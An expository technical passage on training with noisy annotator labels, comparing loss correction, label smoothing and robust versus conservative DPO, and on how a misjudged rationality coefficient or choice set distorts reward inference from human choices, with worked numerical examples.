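Methods for combining labels need several labels per item, or at least a record of who gave which label. Many training sets have neither, so developers train on the labels as they stand. If they expect mistakes, they can build an assumed flip rate $\varepsilon$ into the loss, the penalty that training reduces. The two main ways to do this are loss correction, which is meant to undo the annotators' mistakes, and label smoothing, which keeps the model from fitting any label completely. Raising $\varepsilon$ makes a model trained with loss correction more confident, but makes one trained with label smoothing less confident.

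### Undoing the annotators' mistakes

For a yes/no question, the model gives each item a score $t$, positive for yes and negative for no, and the label $y$ is +1 for yes and −1 for no. The model's probability of yes is $p = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The usual logistic loss, $\ell(t,y) = \log(1+e^{-ty})$, is near zero when the score strongly agrees with the label and large when it strongly disagrees.

In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out how to change such a loss when annotators reverse the correct label with a known probability. If that probability is $\varepsilon$ for both answers and the recorded label is $\tilde y$, the new loss is

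$$\tilde\ell(t,\tilde y) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(t,\tilde y) - \varepsilon\,\ell(t,-\tilde y)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the loss counts a recorded yes as 1.33 of a yes and minus 0.33 of a no. If the correct label is yes, the annotator records yes 80% of the time and no 20%, so the average weight on yes is 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and the average weight on no is 0. The model therefore gets the same loss on average as it would from perfect labels, so statisticians call this loss unbiased.

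For logistic loss there is a simpler way to see what the correction does. Since $\ell(t,-y) = \ell(t,y) + ty$, the formula becomes

$$\tilde\ell(t,\tilde y) = \ell(t,\tilde y) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,t\tilde y.$$

The second term is a bonus for agreeing with the recorded label, and it grows in proportion to the score. The lack of an upper limit on this bonus causes most of the problems with this loss.

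Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) extended the method to many classes in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*. They put the error rates in a matrix $T$, which holds the same information as a Dawid–Skene confusion matrix. Multiplying the losses by the inverse of $T$ gives the unbiased loss, which they call the backward correction.

Their second method, the forward correction, changes the model's predictions instead. It converts the model's probabilities for the true class into probabilities for the recorded label, and compares those with the label. For a recorded yes, the loss is

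$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)\big].$$

The forward correction has a weaker guarantee than the backward correction, which matches the clean loss on average for every possible model. The forward correction only has its minimum in the same place as the clean loss, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Unlike the backward loss, though, the forward loss can never drop below zero.

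The backward correction also becomes unstable when annotators are close to guessing. At $\varepsilon = 0.45$, the corrected loss for a single "yes" label is 5.5 times the loss for "yes" minus 4.5 times the loss for "no". Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing $T$ with the matrix for perfect annotators before inverting it, which amounts to deliberately overestimating the annotators' reliability.

### Smoothing the labels

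Label smoothing is older and simpler. With $K$ classes and a smoothing rate $r$, the recorded class gets a target of $1 - r + r/K$ instead of 1, and every other class gets $r/K$ instead of 0. With two classes and $r = 2\varepsilon$, the targets are $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and the loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(t,\tilde y) + \varepsilon\,\ell(t,-\tilde y) = \ell(t,\tilde y) + \varepsilon\,t\tilde y.$$

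Apart from the scaling, the smoothing loss is the unbiased loss with a minus sign changed to a plus. It therefore penalizes the confident predictions that the unbiased loss rewards.

### What each loss makes of a 74% preference

Suppose careful judges would prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, but the real annotators reverse 20% of those judgements. They then record a preference for A in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of comparisons. If the model sees many comparisons like this one, the average corrected loss is lowest at

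$$p = \frac{0.74-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

and the average smoothed loss is lowest at

$$p = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\times 0.74.$$

| Assumed flip rate | Target with correction | Target with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect annotators) | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 0.20 (the truth) | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.60 |

Correction recovers 0.90 when the assumed error rate is right. At an assumed rate of 0.30, the unbiased loss has a target of 1.10, which no probability can reach, so the score keeps rising for as long as training continues. The same happens at any assumed rate above 0.26. The forward correction also drives $p$ towards 1 in these cases, but its gradient with respect to the score shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches 1. The gradient of the unbiased loss approaches a nonzero constant instead, and the loss falls towards minus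 infinity.

Smoothing never gets close to 0.90, because the noise has already moved the preference towards one half and smoothing moves it further in the same direction. In this example, smoothing with the true flip rate gives a worse probability than assuming that the annotators are perfect.

Underestimating the annotators makes a corrected model overconfident and a smoothed model underconfident. For the corrected model, overestimating and underestimating the annotators by the same amount also have unequal effects on the loss. Assuming a flip rate of 0.15, which overestimates the annotators by five points, gives a target of 0.84 and raises the expected log loss by 0.014 nats. Assuming 0.25, which underestimates them by five points, raises it by 0.084 nats, six times as much.

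None of these errors changes which answer scores higher, because every target in the table is above one half. With equal flip rates for both answers and plenty of data, a wrong $\varepsilon$ below one half changes only the model's confidence, which still matters if the scores are later used to guide training.

### Conservative and robust DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It treats the change in the model's own probabilities as a score. For a prompt with a preferred answer $w$ and a rejected answer $l$, define

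$$h = \log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_0(w)} - \log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_0(l)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the model it started from. DPO sets the probability of the recorded preference to $p = 1/(1+e^{-\lambda h})$ and minimizes $L(w,l) = -\log p$. The constant $\lambda$ controls how far the model moves from its starting point. (Papers usually call it $\beta$, which here means the rationality coefficient.)

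Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two ways of allowing for flipped preferences. Conservative DPO, which they credit to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, is label smoothing:

$$L_{\text{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) + \varepsilon\,L(l,w).$$

Their own method, robust DPO, is the unbiased loss:

$$L_{\text{rob}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) - \varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

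They derive the conservative version from the forward correction. The forward loss is the negative logarithm of a mixture of two probabilities. By Jensen's inequality, this is never more than the same mixture of their negative logarithms. Replacing the first expression with the second moves the minimum substantially, from 0.90 to 0.64 in the 74% example. Chowdhury and colleagues reject both the forward and the conservative losses as biased. This criticism is weaker for the forward loss, because its minimum is in the right place even though its average value differs from that of the clean loss.

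All three DPO losses change the model in the same direction for a given pair, apart from a multiplier. They raise the probability of the recorded winner and lower that of the loser. The multipliers are

$$\text{DPO: } 1-p, \qquad \text{robust: } 1-p+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{conservative: } 1-p-\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, they take these values:

| Model's probability for the recorded preference | DPO | Robust DPO | Conservative DPO |
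|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.43 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.23 | 0.70 |

When the model already agrees strongly with the annotator, conservative DPO slightly weakens that agreement, while robust DPO keeps strengthening it. Robust DPO also pushes the model harder in the wrong direction when the label is wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues answer that fewer than half the labels are wrong, so on balance robust DPO moves the model in the right direction, and faster than the other two losses do.

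That argument is about speed, but where training stops also depends on $\varepsilon$. In the 74% example, when the model gives A a probability of 0.9, the labels for A push that probability up with a total weight of 0.74 × 0.43 = 0.32, and the labels for B push it down with 0.26 × 1.23 = 0.32. The two balance, so training stops at 0.9, the correct value. With $\varepsilon$ set to 0.3, the extra term is 0.75. Even when the model is almost certain of A, the upward weight is 0.74 × 0.75 = 0.56 and the downward weight is 0.26 × 1.75 = 0.46, so training keeps pushing the probability of A up and never settles.

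### Why the best smoothing rate can be negative

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *To Smooth or Not?*, put correction and smoothing on one scale by letting the smoothing rate go below zero. A rate of −0.3 with three classes turns the target (1, 0, 0) into (1.2, −0.1, −0.1). Let $e$ be the true flip rate and $r^*$ the smoothing rate that would work best on clean labels. Then the best rate on noisy labels is

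$$r_{\text{opt}} = \frac{r^* - 2e}{1-2e}.$$

The formula follows from how far a two-class target is from one half. Flips multiply that distance by $1-2e$, and smoothing multiplies it by $1-r$. To reproduce the best clean result, the two together must multiply it by $1-r^*$, so $(1-r)(1-2e) = 1-r^*$, which we solve for $r$. The answer is negative whenever $e$ is greater than $r^*/2$, because the annotators' mistakes have then already smoothed the labels more than the best clean rate would. If clean labels need no smoothing, the best rates for flip rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 are −0.25, −0.67, −1.5 and −4. Smoothing at these rates is the same as using the unbiased loss with the true flip rate. Conservative DPO with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ uses a smoothing rate of +0.4, whereas the formula gives −0.67 for a flip rate of 0.2.

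Wei and colleagues checked this on a two-class dataset called Waveform, where the best rate for clean labels was about zero and gave a training loss of 0.18. With 10% of labels flipped and the matching rate of −0.25, the loss was 0.20. On the same labels, the rate suited to 20% flips gave a loss of −28, and the rate suited to 30% flips gave about −62,000. When 30% of labels were flipped and they used the rate suited to 10%, the loss was 0.60. The loss fell far below zero only when the assumed error rate was too high, which means it underestimated the annotators' reliability.

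Their accuracy results only partly fit the theory. On the Splice dataset with 40% of labels flipped, changing the smoothing rate from 0.8 to −8 raised accuracy from 76.0% to 84.5%, while the same change on clean labels lowered it from 98.0% to 94.3%, which is consistent with the theory. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 20% of labels wrong, rates of 0.8 and −6 both gave 88.9%, against 85.1% with no smoothing. With 60% wrong, the best rate they tried was −6, which amounts to assuming that 77% of the labels are wrong. The ten-class version of the formula gives −2 if $r^*$ is zero.

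Part of the explanation is that accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest score, so it can stay high even when the assumption about the annotators is badly wrong. The formula assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't explain the success of positive smoothing. With limited data, smoothing can help by stopping the model from memorizing individual wrong labels. On the image datasets, training with negative smoothing often got stuck in a poor solution when it started from scratch, so Wei and colleagues also tried starting from a partly trained model and reported the better of the two results.

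### When each item has only one label

The target is 0.90 only if 74% of the training labels favour A, and getting reliably close to that share takes many comparisons of the same kind. With ten labels, annotators who favour A 74% of the time will produce eight or more votes for A in about half of cases, and the corrected target is then 1 or higher even though $\varepsilon$ is right. With 100 labels, the target still reaches 1 or higher about one time in ten.

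When an example has only one label, the corrected target always falls outside the range 0 to 1. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a lone yes has a corrected target of 1.33. Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, analyses flexible models that memorize their targets, and caps such values at 1. The model then learns the label completely, whether it is right or wrong, as it would without the correction. Label smoothing at the same $\varepsilon$ sets the target at 0.8.

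Liu proves that correction is very likely to help on items with many labels but has a substantial chance of doing harm on items with few. With three labels, two for yes and one for no, correction moves the target from 0.67 to 0.78 and smoothing moves it to 0.60. Correction moves the target further toward the majority label, which helps if the majority is right and does harm if it is wrong. Liu therefore calls smoothing the safe choice for rare items. But if annotators are right 80% of the time and the model answers yes as often as its target says, three labels per item give an average error of 17% with correction and 32% with smoothing. Smoothing does better only on the tenth of items where the majority is wrong.

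The case for smoothing is stronger if the model also has to give good probabilities. When yes and no are equally common and every item has a definite answer, Bayes' rule gives a single label from an annotator who is right 80% of the time a 0.8 probability of being true. Smoothing estimates this probability for each label on its own, whereas correction uses the labels as a sample to estimate what the proportion of yes answers would have been without mistakes.

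This is why either error can be the worse one. For a single label with a true flip rate of 0.2, assuming 0.1 adds 0.044 nats to the smoothed model's expected log loss, and assuming 0.3 adds 0.026. Overestimating the annotator is therefore worse, as it was when annotators voted. When a corrected model learns from a large sample, underestimating the annotators is worse, because the developer attributes real disagreement to mistakes.

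The forward correction doesn't prevent memorizing either. Toner and Storkey (2023), in *Label Noise*, consider yes/no items with definite answers and 40% of the labels flipped. A model that knew every correct answer but not which labels were flipped would have an average loss of 0.673. Memorizing the recorded labels can lower the forward-corrected loss to 0.511, and a loss well below 0.673 on a large dataset is a sign of memorizing. They propose using 0.673 as a floor and running the training step in reverse whenever the loss on a batch drops below it, until the loss is back above it.

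The developer has to calculate the floor from an assumed flip rate. If the true rate is 0.4, assuming 0.3 puts the floor at 0.611, which is low enough for the model to memorize some wrong labels. Assuming too high a rate underestimates the annotators, and with a floor this tends to stop even a forward-corrected model before it has learned all it can from the labels. In Toner and Storkey's tests, accuracy was highest when the assumed rate was close to the true rate.

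### Where the assumed rate comes from

Labels alone often can't determine the flip rate. A recorded preference of 74% is consistent with a true preference of 90% and a flip rate of 0.2, a true preference of 74% and no mistakes, or a true preference of 100% and a flip rate of 0.26. It rules out flip rates between 0.26 and one half. If annotators agree 95% of the time on a large group of similar comparisons, and the flip rate is the same everywhere, it can't be more than 5%. This gives developers a simple check against assuming a flip rate so high that the correction diverges. The check is less useful if annotators make more mistakes on close comparisons, as the rationality coefficient implies.

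Patrini and colleagues estimate the error rates from perfect examples, which are items that certainly belong to one class. Any disagreement about those items must be error. If no such items exist, the method counts real disagreement as error too. Suppose careful judges would split 90% to 10% on the most one-sided comparison in the dataset, and the true flip rate is 0.20. The method would estimate a flip rate of 0.26, and the correction would turn a 90% preference into a certainty.

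Natarajan et al. and Chowdhury et al. assume a known flip rate in their proofs, but in practice they choose it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. This can select the wrong rate if the held-out labels contain the same mistakes. Accuracy on those labels is a poor guide to $\varepsilon$, because with equal flip rates $\varepsilon$ hardly affects which answer ranks higher. Log loss on them is lowest when the model predicts 0.74, so using it to choose the rate for a corrected model would favour a flip rate of zero. Validating on a small set of trusted labels would avoid both problems.

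### When annotators miss more than they invent

Many annotators make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Natarajan and colleagues allow for this by writing $\rho_+$ for the probability that a true yes becomes a no, and $\rho_-$ for the reverse. Their general loss is

$$\tilde\ell(t,y) = \frac{(1-\rho_{-y})\,\ell(t,y) - \rho_y\,\ell(t,-y)}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}.$$

A wrong assumption about error rates can change a classifier's decisions as well as its confidence. Suppose moderators miss 30% of harmful messages and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. A classifier trained on their uncorrected labels will flag a message only if the true probability of harm is above two thirds, when the threshold should be one half. If the developer corrects for an assumed error rate of 20% in both directions, the threshold stays at two thirds. The developer has the average of the two rates right, but has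 overestimated how well moderators catch harmful messages and underestimated how well they clear harmless ones.

### How many more labels noise requires

Even a perfectly chosen correction can't replace the information that mistakes destroy. For robust DPO with a simple class of models (log-probabilities built from $d$ fixed features), Chowdhury and colleagues prove that with $n$ preference pairs the error in the learned parameters is at most proportional to

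$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

With a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, a developer needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs to get the same guarantee as with clean labels, because flips shrink the average difference between the two answers by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$ but don't shrink the random scatter in the labels. The developer needs about 1.6 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 0.1, 2.8 at 0.2, 6.3 at 0.3 and 25 at 0.4.

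The factor compares two upper bounds, so it is only a guide. It is accurate for estimating a preference near 50% but too low when the preference is one-sided. At a flip rate of 0.2, estimating the 90% preference from the earlier example as precisely as with clean labels takes about 5.9 times as many labels, because clean labels would be nearly unanimous and so vary little.

A planner who wants the equivalent of 10,000 clean pairs and assumes a flip rate of 0.1 buys 15,625 pairs. If the true rate is 0.3, those are equivalent to only 2,500 clean pairs, and the error bound is twice what the planner intended. If the planner assumes 0.3 and the true rate is 0.1, the planner buys 62,500 pairs when 15,625 would have been enough. Small misjudgements matter more when the true rate is near one half. If it is 0.4, a planner who assumes 0.35 buys fewer than half the labels needed, and one who assumes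 0.45 buys four times as many as needed.

*A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2018) presents its more general bounds as a step towards deciding which data to buy. The same factor gives a rough exchange rate between annotators. A label from someone with a flip rate of 0.1 is worth four from someone with a flip rate of 0.3, so the better annotator is worth hiring at up to four times the price. A buyer who overestimates the cheaper annotator's reliability, putting the flip rate at 0.2 instead of 0.3, would pay the better one at most about 1.8 times as much and could end up with the worse bargain.

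## Theory of inferring goals from fallible human choices

A flip rate treats every mistake alike, but most people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A system that infers someone's goal from their choices can use this pattern. It starts with a set of candidate reward functions, each of which scores every option, and works out how probable the person's choice would be under each one. With an assumed rationality coefficient $\hat\beta$ and a set of options $C$, the usual formula is

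$$P(c \mid r, \hat\beta) = \frac{e^{\hat\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\hat\beta r(c')}},$$

which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. Ghosal and colleagues advise developers who can't estimate β well to err towards underestimating it. Their argument works best for a learner that spreads its belief over a fixed list of goals. It doesn't carry over to every learner, and in the usual way of training chatbots, overestimating β is the more cautious mistake.

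### One mistake under three assumptions

Suppose a person has one of two opposite goals, and the learner thinks them equally likely. The person chooses between two options, one worth a unit more than the other under the true goal and a unit less under the opposite goal. If the person picks the worse option by mistake, Bayes' rule gives the true goal a probability of $1/(1+e^{\hat\beta})$.

| Assumed β | Probability of the true goal after a mistake | After a correct choice |
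|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

If the true β is 1, the person gets choices like this right 73% of the time. Underestimating β as 0.2 adds 0.07 nats to the expected log loss, while overestimating it as 5 adds 0.77, even though both estimates are off by a factor of five.

All three learners would still favor the same goal. Each choice shifts the log-odds by $\hat\beta$ times the amount at stake, so a different $\hat\beta$ changes only the learner's confidence, just as multiplying every weight in a weighted vote by the same positive factor changes the margin but not the winner.

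Ghosal and colleagues generalize the example in three propositions, the third of which concerns mistakes. If the person's choice is worth $g$ less than the best option, then under the true reward that choice has a probability of at most $e^{-\hat\beta g}$, because the sum in the formula includes the best option. With $\hat\beta = 5$, a mistake that loses one unit of reward has a probability under 0.7%, and one that loses two units has a probability under 0.005%. A learner that overestimates the person therefore treats a large mistake as almost conclusive evidence against the true goal, provided some other candidate explains the choice better.

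The second proposition is that the learner becomes more confident as $\hat\beta$ rises. At $\hat\beta = 0$, the learner expects random choices under every reward, so it learns nothing. As $\hat\beta$ grows without limit, the learner rules out every reward under which the choice wasn't the best available. The proof assumes a uniform prior and covers only these two extremes. Confidence needn't rise steadily between them. For example, a learner that is 90% sure of one goal and sees a choice that favors the other by one unit of reward is undecided at $\hat\beta = 2.2$ and 94% sure of the other goal at $\hat\beta = 5$.

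According to the first proposition, when the human never errs, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever $\hat\beta$ is, so underestimating a perfect human would do little harm. But the proof compares only the numerators of the formula, so it is valid only if the denominator is the same for every candidate reward. That is true of the two opposite goals above but not in general.

Suppose a perfect chooser repeatedly picks A over B and C. Under the true reward, A is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0.9 each. Under a rival reward, A is worth 1, B is worth 1.1 and C is worth nothing, so a perfect chooser with that goal would pick B. At $\hat\beta = 1$, the probability of choosing A is 0.36 under the true reward and 0.40 under the rival. A learner that starts out giving the two rewards equal probability therefore gives the true reward a probability of 0.07 after 20 such choices.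 At $\hat\beta = 5$, the same choices raise that probability to 0.97. The first learner expects people to choose almost evenly between options of similar value, so consistent choices of A lead it to favor the reward under which C is worth nothing.

Underestimating β also makes a learner slower to correct a wrong starting belief. A learner that begins 90% sure of the wrong goal needs 11 correct one-unit choices to favor the right one if it assumes β is 0.2, three if it assumes 1, and one if it assumes 5. Whether that slowness helps depends on whether the prior or the person is more trustworthy. In gridworld tests, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a Bayesian learner with little data did best when it was deliberately set to underestimate β, though this result changed with more data.

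### Options the person never had

A learner can also misjudge what the person was able to do. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes someone who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The person wants the cup upright, but the controls are difficult and their best attempt spills 75% of the coffee. The robot considers two goals, keeping the coffee in the cup and pouring it out. We can put numbers on this by scoring each outcome by the share of coffee kept or spilled, and treating the two goals as equally likely beforehand.

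| Spills the robot thinks the person could have produced | Probability of "keep it upright" at assumed β of 1 | At assumed β of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% or 100% (the truth) | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Suppose a robot watches a person spill some coffee. If it overestimates the person's skill, it concludes that they probably wanted to spill it, because someone who wanted the cup upright would have spilled less. This error is much worse when $\hat\beta$, the robot's estimate of how reliably the person chooses the best available option, is high. If the robot instead thinks the person had no alternative, it learns nothing from the demonstration.

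Jonnavittula and Losey prove a general result for a person who always picks the best option available to them. Adding options to the set the robot assumes the person has can only rule out more goals, since the person's choice must then beat more alternatives. Overestimating the set therefore makes the robot overconfident, and in the worst case it becomes certain of the wrong goal. If the robot underestimates the set, the true goal is never ruled out, because the best of all the person's options is also the best of any smaller set that contains it, so at worst the robot learns nothing.

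The guarantee fails if the person can make mistakes. Suppose they could have spilled none, 75% or all of the coffee, and they accidentally spill 75%. At $\hat\beta = 1$, a robot that considers all three options assigns a probability of 0.41 to the true goal, "upright". A robot that overlooks the option of spilling everything underestimates the choice set, but it assigns the true goal a probability of only 0.32.

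Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give nearly the opposite advice, which is to assume that the person chose from a large set of options. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheap one, and a robot infers that they like flashy packaging. They prove that if the person would make the same choice from the true set as from the assumed one, and overestimates and underestimates of the set are symmetric, the gains and losses cancel out, so average regret relative to a robot that knows the true set is zero.

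In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, assuming too few options made the robot overconfident on average when both sets contained the best option, contrary to Jonnavittula and Losey's proposition. The results differ because Freedman and colleagues' robot allowed for noise in the person's choices, so leaving out an option could raise its confidence. For example, if someone spills nothing when they could have spilled 25% or 100%, a robot with $\hat\beta = 1$ gives "upright" a probability of 0.70, but one that overlooks the 25% option gives it 0.73.

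The worst case in those simulations resembles the last row of the table. The person lacks the best option, and the robot overlooks every option worse than the one they chose, so their choice looks to the robot like a deliberate attempt to do badly. Regret averaged 2.06 in cases of this type, compared with 0.23 when the robot assumed extra options but overlooked none.

In the coffee cup example, the robot can follow both recommendations by assuming that the person probably couldn't have done much better but could have done worse. Jonnavittula and Losey's method does roughly this by comparing each demonstration with noisier and simpler versions of itself. Waiting for the person to reveal their limits would take too long. If someone with a β of 5 can either tilt the cup or flip it over, 50 demonstrations have at most a 29% chance of including a flip.

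### When the assumed β changes nothing

Milli and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5 that a maximum-likelihood learner, which picks the single reward that makes the observed choices most probable, takes the same actions whatever β it assumes. This result seems to contradict the case for underestimation.

To see why, suppose a person chooses A over B 73% of the time. The log-odds of that choice are 1, and in the model they equal β times the gap in reward. The learner infers a gap of 5 if it assumes β is 0.2, a gap of 1 if it assumes 1, and a gap of 0.2 if it assumes 5. It prefers A each time. In general, if the true coefficient is β, the learned reward is

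$$\hat r = \frac{\beta}{\hat\beta}\, r,$$

where $r$ is the reward it would have learned with the right coefficient. Multiplying every score by the same positive number never changes which action scores highest.

The second half of the theorem is that a Bayesian learner has no such protection. Its prior describes how large rewards are likely to be as well as which options they favour, so the learner can't rescale them freely. It relies mostly on the choices when $\hat\beta$ is high and mostly on the prior when $\hat\beta$ is low.

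Ghosal and colleagues' propositions and Milli and colleagues' theorem can therefore both hold. Under the third proposition, a mistake makes the true reward look improbable *at its original size*. A learner that can rescale rewards can keep the true reward and shrink it, but one restricted to a fixed list, such as the 1,000 candidate rewards in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, may have to choose a different reward. If the true β is 1 but the learner assumes 5, the true reward shrunk to one-fifth of its size predicts the person's choices, including mistakes, exactly as well as the true model does.

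A learner can rarely rescale the reward freely to offset $\hat\beta$. Milli and colleagues note that after a single order no maximum-likelihood estimate exists, because a larger reward always fits that order better. They suggest limiting the size of the reward, which lets $\hat\beta$ affect the result again. For example, a learner might assign weights to speed and safety, with squares that sum to at most 1. In nine comparisons, a person picks the option with one more unit of speed and equal safety. In a tenth, they give up one unit of speed for two of safety. With $\hat\beta = 0.2$, the learner puts nearly all the weight on speed and treats the tenth choice as a mistake. With $\hat\beta = 5$, it gives safety almost as much weight as speed, and the tenth choice fits the inferred reward. Penalties on large weights, which are common in training neural networks, can have the same effect.

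*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the harmless case to tasks with many steps. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from behaviour.) If the person follows the noisy-choice model and the learner sees enough behaviour to know every choice probability, any error in β leaves the learned ranking of possible policies correct, unless β is infinite. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a model of a perfectly optimal human tolerates no misspecification. Such a model doesn't use how often people choose each option, so it loses the information about how much better one option is than another.

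### Why choices can't reveal β

Because choices depend only on β multiplied by the reward gap, a person who chooses option A 73% of the time may be fairly reliable about a small difference or unreliable about a large one. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), halving either β or the difference in quality cuts someone's accuracy on a pair from 90% to 75%.

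Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves the point with Fisher information, which measures how much a label reveals about each unknown quantity. For a gap $\Delta$ and a choice probability $q$, the information about $\Delta$ and β together is

$$q(1-q)\begin{pmatrix} \beta^2 & \beta\Delta \\ \beta\Delta & \Delta^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second row is the first multiplied by $\Delta/\beta$, so there is only one piece of information for two unknowns. An even split of votes could mean that two answers are equally good or, more dangerously, that one has a serious flaw readers didn't notice.

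There are other ways to estimate β besides calibrating against a known reward. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proposes extra labels on individual responses, which tie the scores to fixed thresholds. Xing suggests recording how long people take to choose. In a dataset of 31,854 judgements about the angles of bars, where the true differences were known, people took an average of 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the largest differences. A single choice carried only 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits. That is still very little per judgement, and judging angles is very different from judging essays.

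A more ambitious aim is to learn the reward and the person's pattern of error together. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that preferring the simplest joint explanation isn't enough to do this.

### When some choices are more reliable than others

Rescaling the reward can account for a single shared β, but not for several different ones. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each annotator a separate coefficient. Suppose one annotator has a β of 2 and another has 0.5, and they disagree about two options that differ by one unit of reward and that two opposite goals rank in opposite order. The first annotator's choice adds 2 to the log-odds of the goal it supports and the second's subtracts 0.5, so the learner should follow the first. Doubling both coefficients changes only the learner's confidence, but swapping them makes it follow the wrong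 person. The learner can estimate the ratio of the coefficients from choices alone if both people judge the same comparisons by the same standard. If one prefers the better answer 73% of the time and the other 62%, the first has about twice the β of the second. The same reasoning applies when one person gives both demonstrations and comparisons and is better at one than the other.

Reliability can also differ from one comparison to the next, and a maximum-likelihood learner can then rank answers wrongly even when every majority is right. In an example of Xing's, answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60%, and B to C 88%, so the majority always picks the better answer. But a Bradley–Terry model with one shared β ranks B first because B beat C by such a wide margin, even though A's advantages were only harder to see. With equal numbers of each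 comparison and log-odds of $\epsilon$, $\epsilon$ and $5\epsilon$, the fitted scores for small $\epsilon$ are about $2.67\epsilon$ for A, $3.33\epsilon$ for B and zero for C. More votes wouldn't help, since these are the scores the model reaches with unlimited data.

In relative terms, the model has overestimated people's reliability on the comparisons that involve A and underestimated it on the other one. No single value of β would fix this. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering β for individual comparisons where feedback is likely to be unreliable, which in effect gives them less weight.

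Xing looked for signs of the problem in people's votes between chatbots on the Chatbot Arena website. No single set of scores could fully explain the win rates among 32 models, and the mismatch was larger than chance would produce. But it was tiny, at 0.0034 bits per comparison before correcting for sampling noise. Differences in taste could also have caused it, since the votes came from many people and prompts. The ranking reversal is possible, but these votes give little reason to think it is common.

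### How a fixed penalty reverses the risk

Chatbot training often weighs the learned reward against a penalty for changing the model. Without the penalty, the model could drift far from sensible text in pursuit of high scores. As Liu and colleagues explain, the standard objective is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r(y)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $y$ is an answer, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are. The best policy is

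$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\lambda}.$$

The size of the reward now matters, because $\lambda$ stays fixed when $\hat r$ changes. Substituting the rescaled reward $\hat r = (\beta/\hat\beta)\,r$ gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\lambda\,\hat\beta/\beta}\right).$$

Misjudging β therefore has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by $\hat\beta/\beta$, so overestimating the annotators' reliability makes the policy more cautious. For example, if a developer assumes β is 1 when it is really 0.5, the learned reward differences are half their proper size, and the policy changes as if the penalty had doubled.

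For example, suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equal probability, $\lambda$ is 1, A is better by 2 units, and the true β is 0.5. The last column shows what happens if the annotators share a bias and the learned reward has the right size but the wrong sign.

| Assumed β | Learned gap | Probability of the better answer | Same, if the learned reward is backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
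| 0.5 (the truth) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

If the learned reward points in the right direction, overestimating and underestimating β do about the same harm. Overestimating β by a factor of two lowers the training objective, computed with the true reward, by 0.083, compared with 0.073 for underestimating it by the same factor. If the learned reward is backwards, overestimating β does much less harm because it changes the model less. In loss correction, underestimating the annotators' reliability also exaggerates preferences.

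β has a true value here only because the penalty fixes the unit of reward. A developer who tunes $\lambda$ by looking at the trained model's answers, or who rescales the rewards to a standard spread before training, may cancel the error without knowing it was there. The risk is greatest when someone reuses an old penalty with less reliable annotators, or adds a hand-written term such as a fixed cost for long answers. The derivation of DPO uses the same objective, so leaving β out has the same effect there.

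### How far a small modelling error can mislead

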